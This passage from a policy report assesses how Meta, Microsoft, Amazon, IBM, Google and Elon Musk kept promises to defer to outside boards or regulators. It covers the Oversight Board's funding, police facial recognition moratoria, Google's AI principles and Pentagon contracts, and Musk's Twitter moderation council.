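Meta committed $130 million to the board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised annual funding through 2027. Reuters reported in April 2025 that this funding was $35 million or more a year, but *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (Reuters, 2026) gives the figure as $30 million or more.

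In April 2026 Tech Brew, citing the newsletter Platformer, reported that Meta had told Oversight Board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. The board had already taken significant budget cuts in 2026 and expected more. Meta and the board were discussing a compromise, and one option was a full separation in which the board would serve other platforms and find its own funding. Ending all funding was reportedly not Meta's preferred option.

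On 28 May the board announced additional funding that pays for its operations through 2028, but did not disclose the amount. Co-chair Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would also keep referring difficult cases and replying publicly to recommendations. The funding removes the risk of closure at the end of 2027 but does not contradict Platformer's report, which was about the years after 2028.

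The trust protects the board from punishment for a single unwelcome ruling, but less so when the money is close to running out. The board needs a new grant every few years, which gives it a reason to avoid angering the company that pays it, though its criticism in 2025 and 2026 was still blunt.

### Four areas of law

Zuckerberg's other promise was to support binding rules. The four areas turned out quite differently.

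In 2019, Zuckerberg suggested that regulation could set baselines for what harmful content platforms prohibit and require them to build systems that keep it "to a bare minimum". The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It leaves most definitions of illegal content to other laws but requires platforms to assess the risks their services create, reduce them, pay for outside audits and publish data on removals. These requirements are close to what Zuckerberg described, and Meta publishes the reports.

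By January 2025, though, he was complaining that Europe had "an ever-increasing number of laws, institutionalizing censorship". He said Meta would work with Trump to push back against governments that wanted to censor more. He did not name the Digital Services Act, and he proposed no better law. When a Fox presenter asked Kaplan whether the changes were partly meant to keep Washington from regulating Meta, Kaplan answered with the First Amendment. (He did say that protecting teenagers was an area where Congress could act.)

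Meta's record on elections began better. In his 2020 article, Zuckerberg supported two bills then before Congress: the Honest Ads Act, which would have extended disclosure rules for broadcast political advertising to the internet, and the Deter Act, against foreign interference. Both would have set binding rules of the kind he had described, and he backed them publicly while their outcome was still open. The Honest Ads Act expired with that Congress, so Facebook never had to comply with it.

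The EU passed a law on political advertising that covers ads about political issues as well as candidates. Zuckerberg had said existing laws mostly failed to cover issue ads. Although Meta had asked governments to decide what counts as a political ad, it stopped selling political ads in the EU when the law's main rules took effect in October 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Google withdrew too, so the objection was probably more than an excuse.

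Zuckerberg wanted more countries to adopt privacy rules like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, with penalties for companies such as his own. Meta has since contested penalties in court, which does not break a promise to support the laws behind them. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the EU regulation in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and Meta appealed. In the New Mexico case, which grew out of the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Meta's lawyers argued for a penalty of no more than $3.4 billion.

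Zuckerberg had said that regulation should protect "your right to choose how your information is used". From November 2023, Meta gave European users a choice between paying for a subscription and accepting personalised ads. The European Commission decided that this did not let users consent freely, and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under another law, the Digital Markets Act. Meta disputed that decision as well.

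Data portability has caused the least conflict. The Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to let users move their data since March 2024. Meta challenged the law's application to Messenger and Marketplace, but not to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Before Zuckerberg asked for a law, the company had transfer tools and had backed the Data Transfer Project, a shared technical standard. A portability rule also helps a company attract users from its rivals, so this was probably the easiest of the four promises to keep.

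### Lobbying and election money

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up 8% from the year before and more than any other large technology company, according to Raw Story. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money's influence in politics, put the total for eight large technology companies at $71 million, which makes Meta's share about 37%. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, roughly $900,000 less than a year earlier. These totals do not show Meta's position on any bill.

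Meta put $65 million into state politics through four super PACs. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes two existing groups and two new ones, one for Republican candidates and one for Democrats. The spending began in Texas and Illinois in early 2026. The groups were especially active in primaries in states considering AI laws or a halt to new data centres. In California, Meta's group spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

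Meta later took some of the money back. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million of the $45 million it had received, in July and August. The California group returned $3 million of its $20 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. The remaining $40 million is still well above what Meta spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025.

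This money is only indirect evidence about the 2019 promise. AI was not one of the four areas Zuckerberg wanted regulated, although he did ask for clear rules on how privacy law should apply to it. He also said then that he preferred a common framework to rules that vary by country and state, so Meta's opposition to state AI laws, such as California's SB 1047 in 2024, is not in itself a reversal. But a company that wants elected governments to decide, and then spends money to elect the legislators least likely to regulate it, is influencing the decision it said it would accept.

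### Two grades

Meta has partly kept its promise of an independent board. It has funded the board since before the board opened, answered its recommendations and followed unwelcome rulings such as the one on Hun Sen's video. That is much more than it did for its voting users. But Zuckerberg's pledge was about important decisions on speech, and he did not consult the board on the hate speech rules before the January 2025 overhaul, the most important such decision since the board opened.

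Meta dropped its promise to support regulation. "Kept in part" would be a fair judgment if the promise had covered only elections, privacy and portability, because Meta supported the Honest Ads Act and generally complied with European law. But harmful content was the area where Zuckerberg had most clearly said that a private company should not decide alone, and there he rewrote the rules himself and sought the US government's help against foreign regulators.

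## Police use of facial recognition at Microsoft, Amazon and IBM

In June 2020 Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police until there was a national law on it, whereas Zuckerberg had asked for regulation without promising to hold anything back until it came. Amazon and IBM restricted their own products the same week as Microsoft, on different terms.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had asked for such a law two years earlier, in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018). He wrote that letting technology companies decide how governments could use the software, as some people wanted, was "an inadequate substitute for decision making by the public and its representatives". He deferred to lawmakers on how much surveillance people should accept for safety, and wanted Congress to appoint a bipartisan expert commission and then legislate. He listed questions for the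 law to settle, such as whether police could treat a match as evidence of guilt and how accurate the software had to be.

He said Microsoft would move "more deliberately" and had already turned down some customers, but he did not offer to stop selling facial recognition in the meantime. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California published a reply that asked Congress for a moratorium and asked companies to stop selling the technology to governments.

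Part of the debate was about accuracy. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and a Chinese company guessed a person's sex from a photo. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji later found a similar gap in Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. In 2018 the ACLU ran photos of members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that false matches showed the need for a suitable threshold for how alike two faces must be before the software reports a match.

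Better software can reduce these errors, but it would also make it easier for a government to track everyone who attends a rally, one of Smith's own examples.

### Three announcements in one week

The promises came during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced his company's withdrawal in a letter to five members of Congress, which Bernoff reproduces in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. Amazon published a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Smith spoke at a Washington Post event, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*.

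| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stopped | Offering "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software to anyone | Police use of its facial recognition | Sales of facial recognition to US police departments |
| What would end the restraint | Nothing stated | The passing of one year | A national law "grounded in human rights" |
| Federal agencies | No exception stated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
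| Foreign police | No exception stated | Not mentioned, but no limit to the US | Not covered |
| Resellers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Other exceptions | Support for existing clients | Groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children | None stated |

(The exception for IBM's existing clients comes from an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.)

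Only Microsoft made its promise conditional on a law. Amazon hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time", but its pause would end whether or not Congress acted. IBM asked for a "national dialogue on whether and how" US police should use the technology, a request too vague to check. IBM's head of government affairs, Padilla, was more specific about legislation in a letter urging Congress to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act. That bill would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras, according to a report collected in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*.

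The companies probably gave up little revenue at first by making these promises. Microsoft had no US police customers for the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police without new* (2020). Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* cites TechCrunch's suggestion that IBM earned little or nothing from facial recognition. Amazon had more to lose, because it had been selling Rekognition to police. But most police departments bought from lesser-known firms, The Independent noted, so the promises did little to stop police from using facial recognition.

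Six days after Smith's announcement, the ACLU released emails showing that Microsoft had repeatedly pitched its software to the Drug Enforcement Administration between September 2017 and December 2018. ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System to Federal Law* describes demonstrations, a training session and a pilot. The agency declined to buy in November 2018, partly because of public concern about the FBI's use of the technology, according to Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly tried to sell facial recognition tech to the DEA*. Microsoft was pitching to the DEA in the same months that Smith was asking Congress for rules. His announcement gave up customers Microsoft did not have and did not address agencies like the DEA. The ACLU said that Microsoft refused to say whether it would still sell to such agencies.

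### Amazon's extension and the FBI

In May 2021, with its one-year moratorium almost over, Amazon extended it "until further notice". Amazon gave no reason, and Congress had passed no law, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Extends Moratorium On Police Use of Facial Recognition Software* (2021). Amazon could have let the moratorium lapse without breaking its promise, so the extension counts in its favour.

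Amazon later narrowed the moratorium's wording, however. The 2020 statement covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". By 2022, Amazon was telling shareholders that the moratorium applied to police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Its current terms also exempt searches for missing persons, which is similar to the exception it made at the start.

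In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department had listed Project Tyr, an FBI project using Rekognition. The department described the project as finding nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images, and did not mention facial recognition. Neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI had access to that feature. Amazon replied that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false" and that Rekognition does many things besides comparing faces. Project Tyr may well use only those other features, but Amazon's reply leaves open whether the moratorium covers the FBI at all.

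Under Amazon's terms of service, the moratorium might not cover every law enforcement agency. In the May 2026 version, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sets rules for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public about its use. A later clause bans the same use by "police departments". If the two terms meant the same thing, the rules would apply to almost nobody. Amazon presumably doesn't count some law enforcement agencies as police departments, and it links to an FBI statement as a model of public disclosure. Alternatively, it may be keeping the rules ready for when the moratorium ends.

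The FBI's 2025 inventory lists about five new projects that suggest facial matches as investigative leads, four of them already in use, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). The FBI names the supplier of only one of its high-impact law enforcement systems, so its disclosures don't show whether Microsoft, Amazon or IBM supplies the others.

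Charles Forrest, a former AWS account manager who sued the company over his dismissal, alleges that UK police ran Rekognition on millions of mugshots despite the moratorium. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon first stressed that a voluntary moratorium is not a legal obligation, then denied breaching it. Forrest's documents remain unverified, so his claim doesn't affect the grade here.

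### IBM's British contracts

Two months after Krishna's letter, the UK Home Office hired IBM for £7 million to build an interface for searching police databases, including for biometric matches, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. The interface would use a matching algorithm that the police already had.

Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* describes a larger contract that followed in 2023, worth £54.7 million, for a Home Office platform that would start with fingerprints, then add face matching for immigration and finally for law enforcement. The platform uses one-to-many matching, which compares one person's photo with a whole database. In September 2020, IBM had called one-to-many matching the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other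 abuses.

IBM denied any conflict, saying that the platform was not general-purpose software and could not process video, which is normally needed to pick faces out of a crowd. The first claim fits the wording of the promise, since IBM was building a system for one client and had not put a product back on the market. But IBM had never clearly defined "general purpose", and its reasons for leaving the market, which were about what police might do with the technology, apply to a custom system too. TechSpot found from archived copies that Krishna's letter had by then disappeared from IBM's website, apparently in early 2022.

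### Microsoft's terms of service

Microsoft wrote its promise into its contracts and extended it in some ways. Since June 2022, new customers have had to apply for access to its facial recognition, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The terms forbid use "by or for" US police departments, so resellers cannot legitimately supply those departments either.

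In May 2024 Microsoft added the same ban to Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. The first published version barred US police from using the service for any purpose, which a spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* called a mistake. Police may use the models for other work.

Microsoft's April 2025 code of conduct bars facial recognition for any "state or local police department in the United States". It also bars police anywhere in the world from using live facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras to identify people on the street, and this second ban does not depend on a law. Microsoft had earlier refused a California police department's request for such a system, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

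The words "state or local" leave out federal agencies. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its face service also lists permitted government uses, including identifying a suspect police have already caught, if the law authorises it and the courts are independent. Foreign police can therefore be customers, and it seems the FBI can too. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft has sold the service to any federal law enforcement agency.

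### The law Microsoft wanted

Microsoft was also trying to shape the rules. In March 2020, three months before Smith's promise, Microsoft's home state of Washington enacted Senate Bill 6280, on the use of facial recognition by state and local government. Microsoft supported the bill, and Smith praised the resulting law. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Joe Nguyen, was a program manager at Microsoft. Washington's legislators sit part-time, and many have other jobs.

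The law lets police use facial recognition, but an agency must first publish a report on how it will use the system, and a person must review decisions with serious consequences. Police generally need a warrant for ongoing surveillance or real-time identification, except in emergencies. Suppliers must let outsiders test their software for accuracy across different groups. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 2020 that a Washington bill based on Smith's proposals had "failed twice", but it was probably referring to the Washington Privacy Act, a broader bill that failed in 2019 and 2020.

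Senate Bill 6280 addresses several of the questions on Smith's 2018 list, so Microsoft backed a binding rule of the kind it had described. Civil liberties groups wanted much more. In June 2020, Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, called on Microsoft to stop promoting bills in several states, including California, that would "legitimize and expand" police use of facial recognition. Activists wanted outright bans, and none of the three companies supported one in its June announcement. IBM came closest, because the federal bill it endorsed contained the body camera ban. Amazon called for "stronger regulations" but named no bill in its statement.

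A company can defer to lawmakers and still tell them what it thinks. Smith had a reasonable argument against a total ban, since police might use the technology to find a missing child. But once Microsoft had tied its sales to a law, it had a commercial interest in what that law said, because a permissive law could reopen the market and a ban would close it for good. Asking for a weak law is compatible with deference only if the company would also obey a strict one without trying to get around it, and Congress has never passed a strict law that would test this.

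The Washington law gave Microsoft some legal cover for selling to police, but the company made a national law its condition, and police in Seattle still cannot use its facial recognition. This counts against the most cynical reading, that Microsoft only wanted legal cover for such sales.

### When the law never comes

Congress had passed no law on police use of facial recognition by mid-2026, six years after the promises. The House of Representatives approved the Justice in Policing Act in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate passed neither version. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* still described the company's ban as in place pending regulation.

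Microsoft has to go without sales of facial recognition to police while Congress fails to act, whereas Facebook was free to do as it liked when its users never reached its turnout threshold. A promise is worth more if the company loses money while it waits, because it then gains nothing from setting a condition that can't be met.

Even so, only Microsoft's own policy stops US police from using its software, an arrangement Smith called inadequate in 2018. The company can also interpret its own condition. Smith spoke of a "national law", whereas the *Transparency Note* refers to "strong regulation, grounded in human rights", which a state law might satisfy. Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future made a similar complaint about Amazon, telling FedScoop that such companies can decide what "their word means".

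### Three grades

Microsoft kept its promise. It has refused to sell facial recognition to police for six years and has applied the ban to new products, which has cost it some revenue, though probably not much. The promise could also be called untested, because the company has never had to accept a law it disliked.

Amazon partly kept its promise to suspend police use of its facial recognition. It kept the suspension in place for much longer than the year it had announced, and nobody has proved a breach. But it later narrowed the promise's wording, and it has not made clear whether the promise covers federal investigators.

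IBM also kept its promise in part. It withdrew its general-purpose software and backed a specific federal bill, which is more than Amazon did. It later agreed to build one-to-many face matching for the British police. If IBM's stated reasons matter more than the phrase "general purpose", one could fairly say it dropped the promise.

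## Google's outside ethics boards and its AI principles

While Microsoft waited for lawmakers to set the rules for facial recognition, Google tried asking panels of experts to judge its AI work. It promised the first panel, an ethics board, in 2014. Google also set its own limits in its 2018 AI principles, but removed the most concrete ones in 2025.

### An ethics board with secret members

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for $600 million in January 2014. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article, describes a contract that gave this board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work) if the company ever built it. TIME reported in 2024 that the founders had also obtained a promise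 that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes.

It is much less clear who would have made the decisions. All three founders reportedly sat on the board, and neither company named the other members. The Guardian asked for details several times. It got one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Hassabis said DeepMind had convened the board, which he called "an internal board". Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes what seems to be the same body. In that account, it met only once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, with Hassabis and Google co-founder Larry Page among those present. No decision by the board has become public.

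DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, similar to a non-profit's. They argued that no single company should control such powerful AI, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. Google had called off the talks that spring, and an internal council of mostly Google executives continued to oversee DeepMind's work. The talks were private and produced no public promise to assess, but they suggest that the founders did not think the 2014 board was enough.

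Google dropped the promise of an ethics board. An internal board with a secret membership never gave anyone outside the company the decision, whatever the terms of the contract. One could still call the promise untested, since Google has not announced that it has built artificial general intelligence and the contract may still exist.

### The health reviewers

DeepMind's health business had much more serious outside scrutiny. It worked with hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, mainly on Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of sudden kidney damage. When DeepMind launched the business in 2016, it recruited nine unpaid reviewers, including Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, who chaired the panel. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that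 DeepMind had wanted people "who could be angry and critical".

DeepMind Health's independent reviewers had broad access to the company's work and did not have to sign non-disclosure agreements (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). They could commission outside experts of their choice at DeepMind's expense, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Their findings were advisory, since they had no power to stop a project. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the head of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies that handle sensitive data to set up similar panels.

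The panel made good use of this freedom. It paid for a legal opinion on the agreement under which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind patient records. In July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law by supplying those records to test Streams. She agreed with the panel's lawyer that DeepMind had only processed the data on the trust's behalf, which left the trust responsible. A security audit found minor weaknesses, which DeepMind dealt with. The reviewers also criticised DeepMind for doing too little to involve patients, and a year later they reported that patient involvement had improved more than any other area.

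Some of the terms changed in 2018. At the reviewers' suggestion, DeepMind began paying each of them £6,157 a year because the workload had grown. It also asked for five working days' notice before they published anything outside the annual report. The panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would jointly nominate new reviewers, but a DeepMind executive would make the final decision.

In June 2018 the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told it "to do something which it has promised not to do today". They advised DeepMind to find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

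Five months later, DeepMind announced that it was handing the health business to Google. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* reported that the panel would close, and quoted the explanation that the panel was a governance structure for a UK entity, whereas the business would now be part of a global effort. Google completed the takeover in September 2019 (DeepMind, 2019). MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* later reported that Google was discontinuing the app.

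A global business may well need a different panel, but that is a reason to enlarge or replace the old one. The reviewers had just written 12 principles that they said should apply worldwide, and DeepMind had agreed to let them judge it against those principles every year.

DeepMind partly kept this promise. For two years it paid for criticism of itself and acted on some of it. But the panel closed just as the business passed to the owner that had worried the reviewers.

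### Nine days in 2019

Google's next panel was meant to advise the whole company. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) introduced its eight members on 26 March. They included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. Two other members were Dyan Gibbens, who ran an automation company that worked in energy and defence, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

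Within a week Acquisti withdrew, saying the council was not the "right forum" for him, Mobile World Live reported. Almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others signed a letter against the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). They objected mainly to James, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google ended the council, which had never met, and promised to "find different ways of getting outside opinions".

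Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, thought the end of the council was a real loss. The council would have spent a whole day, about a quarter of the time Google expected from its members, testing a draft policy on face recognition. Bryson believed that Google had deliberately chosen outspoken people who disagreed with one another, and that they would have examined the policy rigorously. Google presumably went on to use a policy that the council had not examined.

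Bryson also wrote that Google never meant the council to have executive control. Walker's announcement promised "diverse perspectives to inform our work", which is an offer to consult, not a pledge to defer. Google dropped that offer, although it could have replaced a member or let the others meet without James. The objection to the membership would have been weaker if Google had not picked every member itself.

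### The principles and their revision

The council was supposed to help Google with hard cases under its AI principles, which the company had written in response to an employee protest. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google let the contract expire. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, then published the principles. They ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", though Pichai said Google would continue other work with the military.

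Google set and interpreted these limits itself, so they were not a promise to defer either. The surveillance rule came closest, because it used a standard from outside the company.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed both limits. In a blog post, Hassabis, by then head of the merged Google DeepMind, and the senior vice president James Manyika argued that the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved, and described a global competition for AI leadership (TRT World, *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare*, 2025). They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" (AFP in Fortune, 2025). The revision came a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration (AFP in Fortune, 2025).

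In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and consistency with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). A reader could have checked a contract against the old weapons rule, but to check one against the new wording, they would first have to know what Google considers appropriate. In a letter, Senator Markey's office similarly criticized the "vague language" in the blog post, which did not mention that Google had removed the old limits.

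### Military contracts

Google's military work began to grow before the revision and grew faster afterwards. The table combines a history from The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* with the July 2025 awards described in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Gemini is Google's main family of AI models.

| Date | Google's decision |
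|---|---|
| December 2022 | Won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract |
| July 2025 | Became one of four AI companies hired to develop uses of AI for national security |
| December 2025 | Supplied Gemini for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its staff |
| February 2026 | Left a $100 million contest to build voice control for drone swarms |
| March 2026 | Provided AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of three million on unclassified networks |
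| April 2026 | Agreed to provide Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose" |

Under the April agreement, Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. But the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He found the terms looser than those OpenAI had published from its own deal, though OpenAI had released only a small part of its contract. Google also can't see what the Pentagon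 asks its models to do on a classified network.

A reasonable argument for such terms is that, in a democracy, elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a technology, and a supplier that keeps a veto puts its own judgment above theirs. By that reasoning, Google has now deferred to the government. But the Pentagon is also the customer, and the only limit it has accepted is existing law. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. If lawmakers have not yet addressed a use, "any lawful purpose" lets the agency that wants it decide.

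More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked Pichai in a letter to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could neither see nor stop harmful uses on classified networks. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. The letter eventually gathered around a thousand signatures, far fewer than the 2018 petition.

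Staff had also lost some of their means of organising. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened workers' position. Google could also point to its rivals OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted similar terms. Only Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk.

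Some employees left. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts, and Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October. The BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). The former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". The 2018 version had a rule against weapons, so this may be true only of the 2025 version.

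Google dropped the two limits it set in 2018. It says it still supports a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but it signed a contract that doesn't oblige the Pentagon to avoid either.

### Pichai's call for rules and Hassabis's standards body

In January 2020 Pichai wrote in the Financial Times that AI was too important not to regulate, and that companies could not simply let market forces decide how people used it. He wanted rules in proportion to the risk but did not name a decision that Google would hand over, so this was a general call for regulation rather than a promise to defer.

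Google was less enthusiastic about specific legislation. TIME reported in 2023 that it had lobbied European officials to reduce the EU AI Act's burden on large AI providers. It also objected to California's SB 1047 in 2024. In July 2025 Google said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but warned that the code and the Act could slow Europe's development of AI. None of this contradicts Pichai's article, which was vague enough for Google to call almost any bill disproportionate.

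Hassabis made a more specific proposal in an essay on 14 July 2026. He called for a US-led body for frontier AI, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Google had published a plan for federal regulation modelled on FINRA in June, according to Lawfare.

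Under Demis Hassabis's plan for an AI watchdog, the leading AI companies would fund the body, and private companies would supply most of its computing power and technical staff. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, SiliconANGLE reported. At first, companies could voluntarily submit new models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviews could later become a condition of selling in the US market, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) noted that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if reviewers found major risks. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted it running before the end of the year.

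The Trump administration was already considering something similar. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI standards body under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

A voluntary start has practical advantages. Testers could begin work before Congress agreed on a law, and they could learn which tests are useful before anyone made them compulsory. But FINRA can discipline stockbrokers because they can't opt out of it. Until reviews became mandatory, an AI company could skip them or ignore a bad result, and Google would have deferred only when it wanted to. (Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a federal agency that could block releases from the first day.)

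Critics quoted by Axios also fear that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, since they already have the lawyers and security teams needed to comply and smaller rivals do not. A board of independent experts would offer some protection, but less if it relied on Google and its competitors for staff and computers as well as money, because the companies could then slow an unwelcome investigation without cutting the board's budget.

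Hassabis's pledge is untested. Keeping it will be difficult when reviewers object to a Gemini model that Google is ready to release while a competitor is about to release its own.

### Did conditions change?

Google's defence of the 2025 revision, that conditions had changed, is partly right. In 2018 a company could more easily tell whether it was building AI for a weapon, because most systems did one job. Gemini can summarise maintenance records or help to choose targets, and a rule about what Google builds barely covers what customers do with it. Google therefore had a good reason to extend the weapons rule to customers' uses, but it deleted the rule instead.

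The argument from competition is weaker. In 2018, too, refusing military work meant that a rival could take it, and the data company Palantir did take over Maven, yet the principles contained no exception for competition. If a company drops a limit once its competitors become a threat, the limit only ever applied while keeping it did the company little harm.

Google could also argue that reviewers inside the company work better than an outside board. They know the products and can see contracts before anyone signs them, and some can get access to classified work. The drone swarm contest is the best evidence for this view. Google had advanced when it withdrew, and records seen by Bloomberg show that it did so after an internal ethics review, so internal review can still lead Google to give up business.

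However, Google's official explanation was a lack of "resourcing", and the public learned of the review only because reporters obtained records. When an internal reviewer approves a contract, outsiders have even less to examine. The health panel published its criticisms, which led to changes that anyone could check. Google closed the 2019 council before its first meeting, so it does not show that outside boards fail. Google could use both kinds of review, with insiders examining every contract and outsiders free to publish what they find. DeepMind Health did roughly that until Google took it over.

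## Elon Musk's moderation council, user polls and calls for AI regulation

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, bought the social network Twitter, now called X, for $44 billion in October 2022. Within two months he had offered to share decisions about it with a council of outsiders and then with its users. He never appointed anyone to the council, whereas Google had chosen the members of its 2019 advisory council before it cancelled the first meeting. Musk has a better record on AI regulation, which he has asked governments to introduce for years.

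### The council

On 28 October 2022 Musk tweeted that Twitter would form a "content moderation council with widely diverse viewpoints", and would not make major content decisions or reinstate accounts until the council met. Engadget's *Elon Musk says Twitter will form a 'moderation council'* noted that he named no members and gave no timetable. He also did not say whether Twitter would have to follow the council's advice. But the condition he set was unusually clear, because anyone could see whether the council had met and whether banned accounts had come back.

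A few days later Musk repeated the promise in a private meeting with civil rights groups, including the NAACP and Color of Change, and invited them all to join the council. *‘Musk either changed his mind or lied’* (Birnbaum, 2022) reports that they heard nothing more about it. Fortune (2022) reported that on 2 November he said publicly that the council would include "the civil rights community and groups who face hate-fueled violence".

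Musk restored Donald Trump's account on 19 November, 22 days after the original promise. Hearing (2022) reported in *Musk is running a new poll* that by 24 November Musk had also restored the accounts of the rapper Kanye West, the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene and the online personality Andrew Tate.

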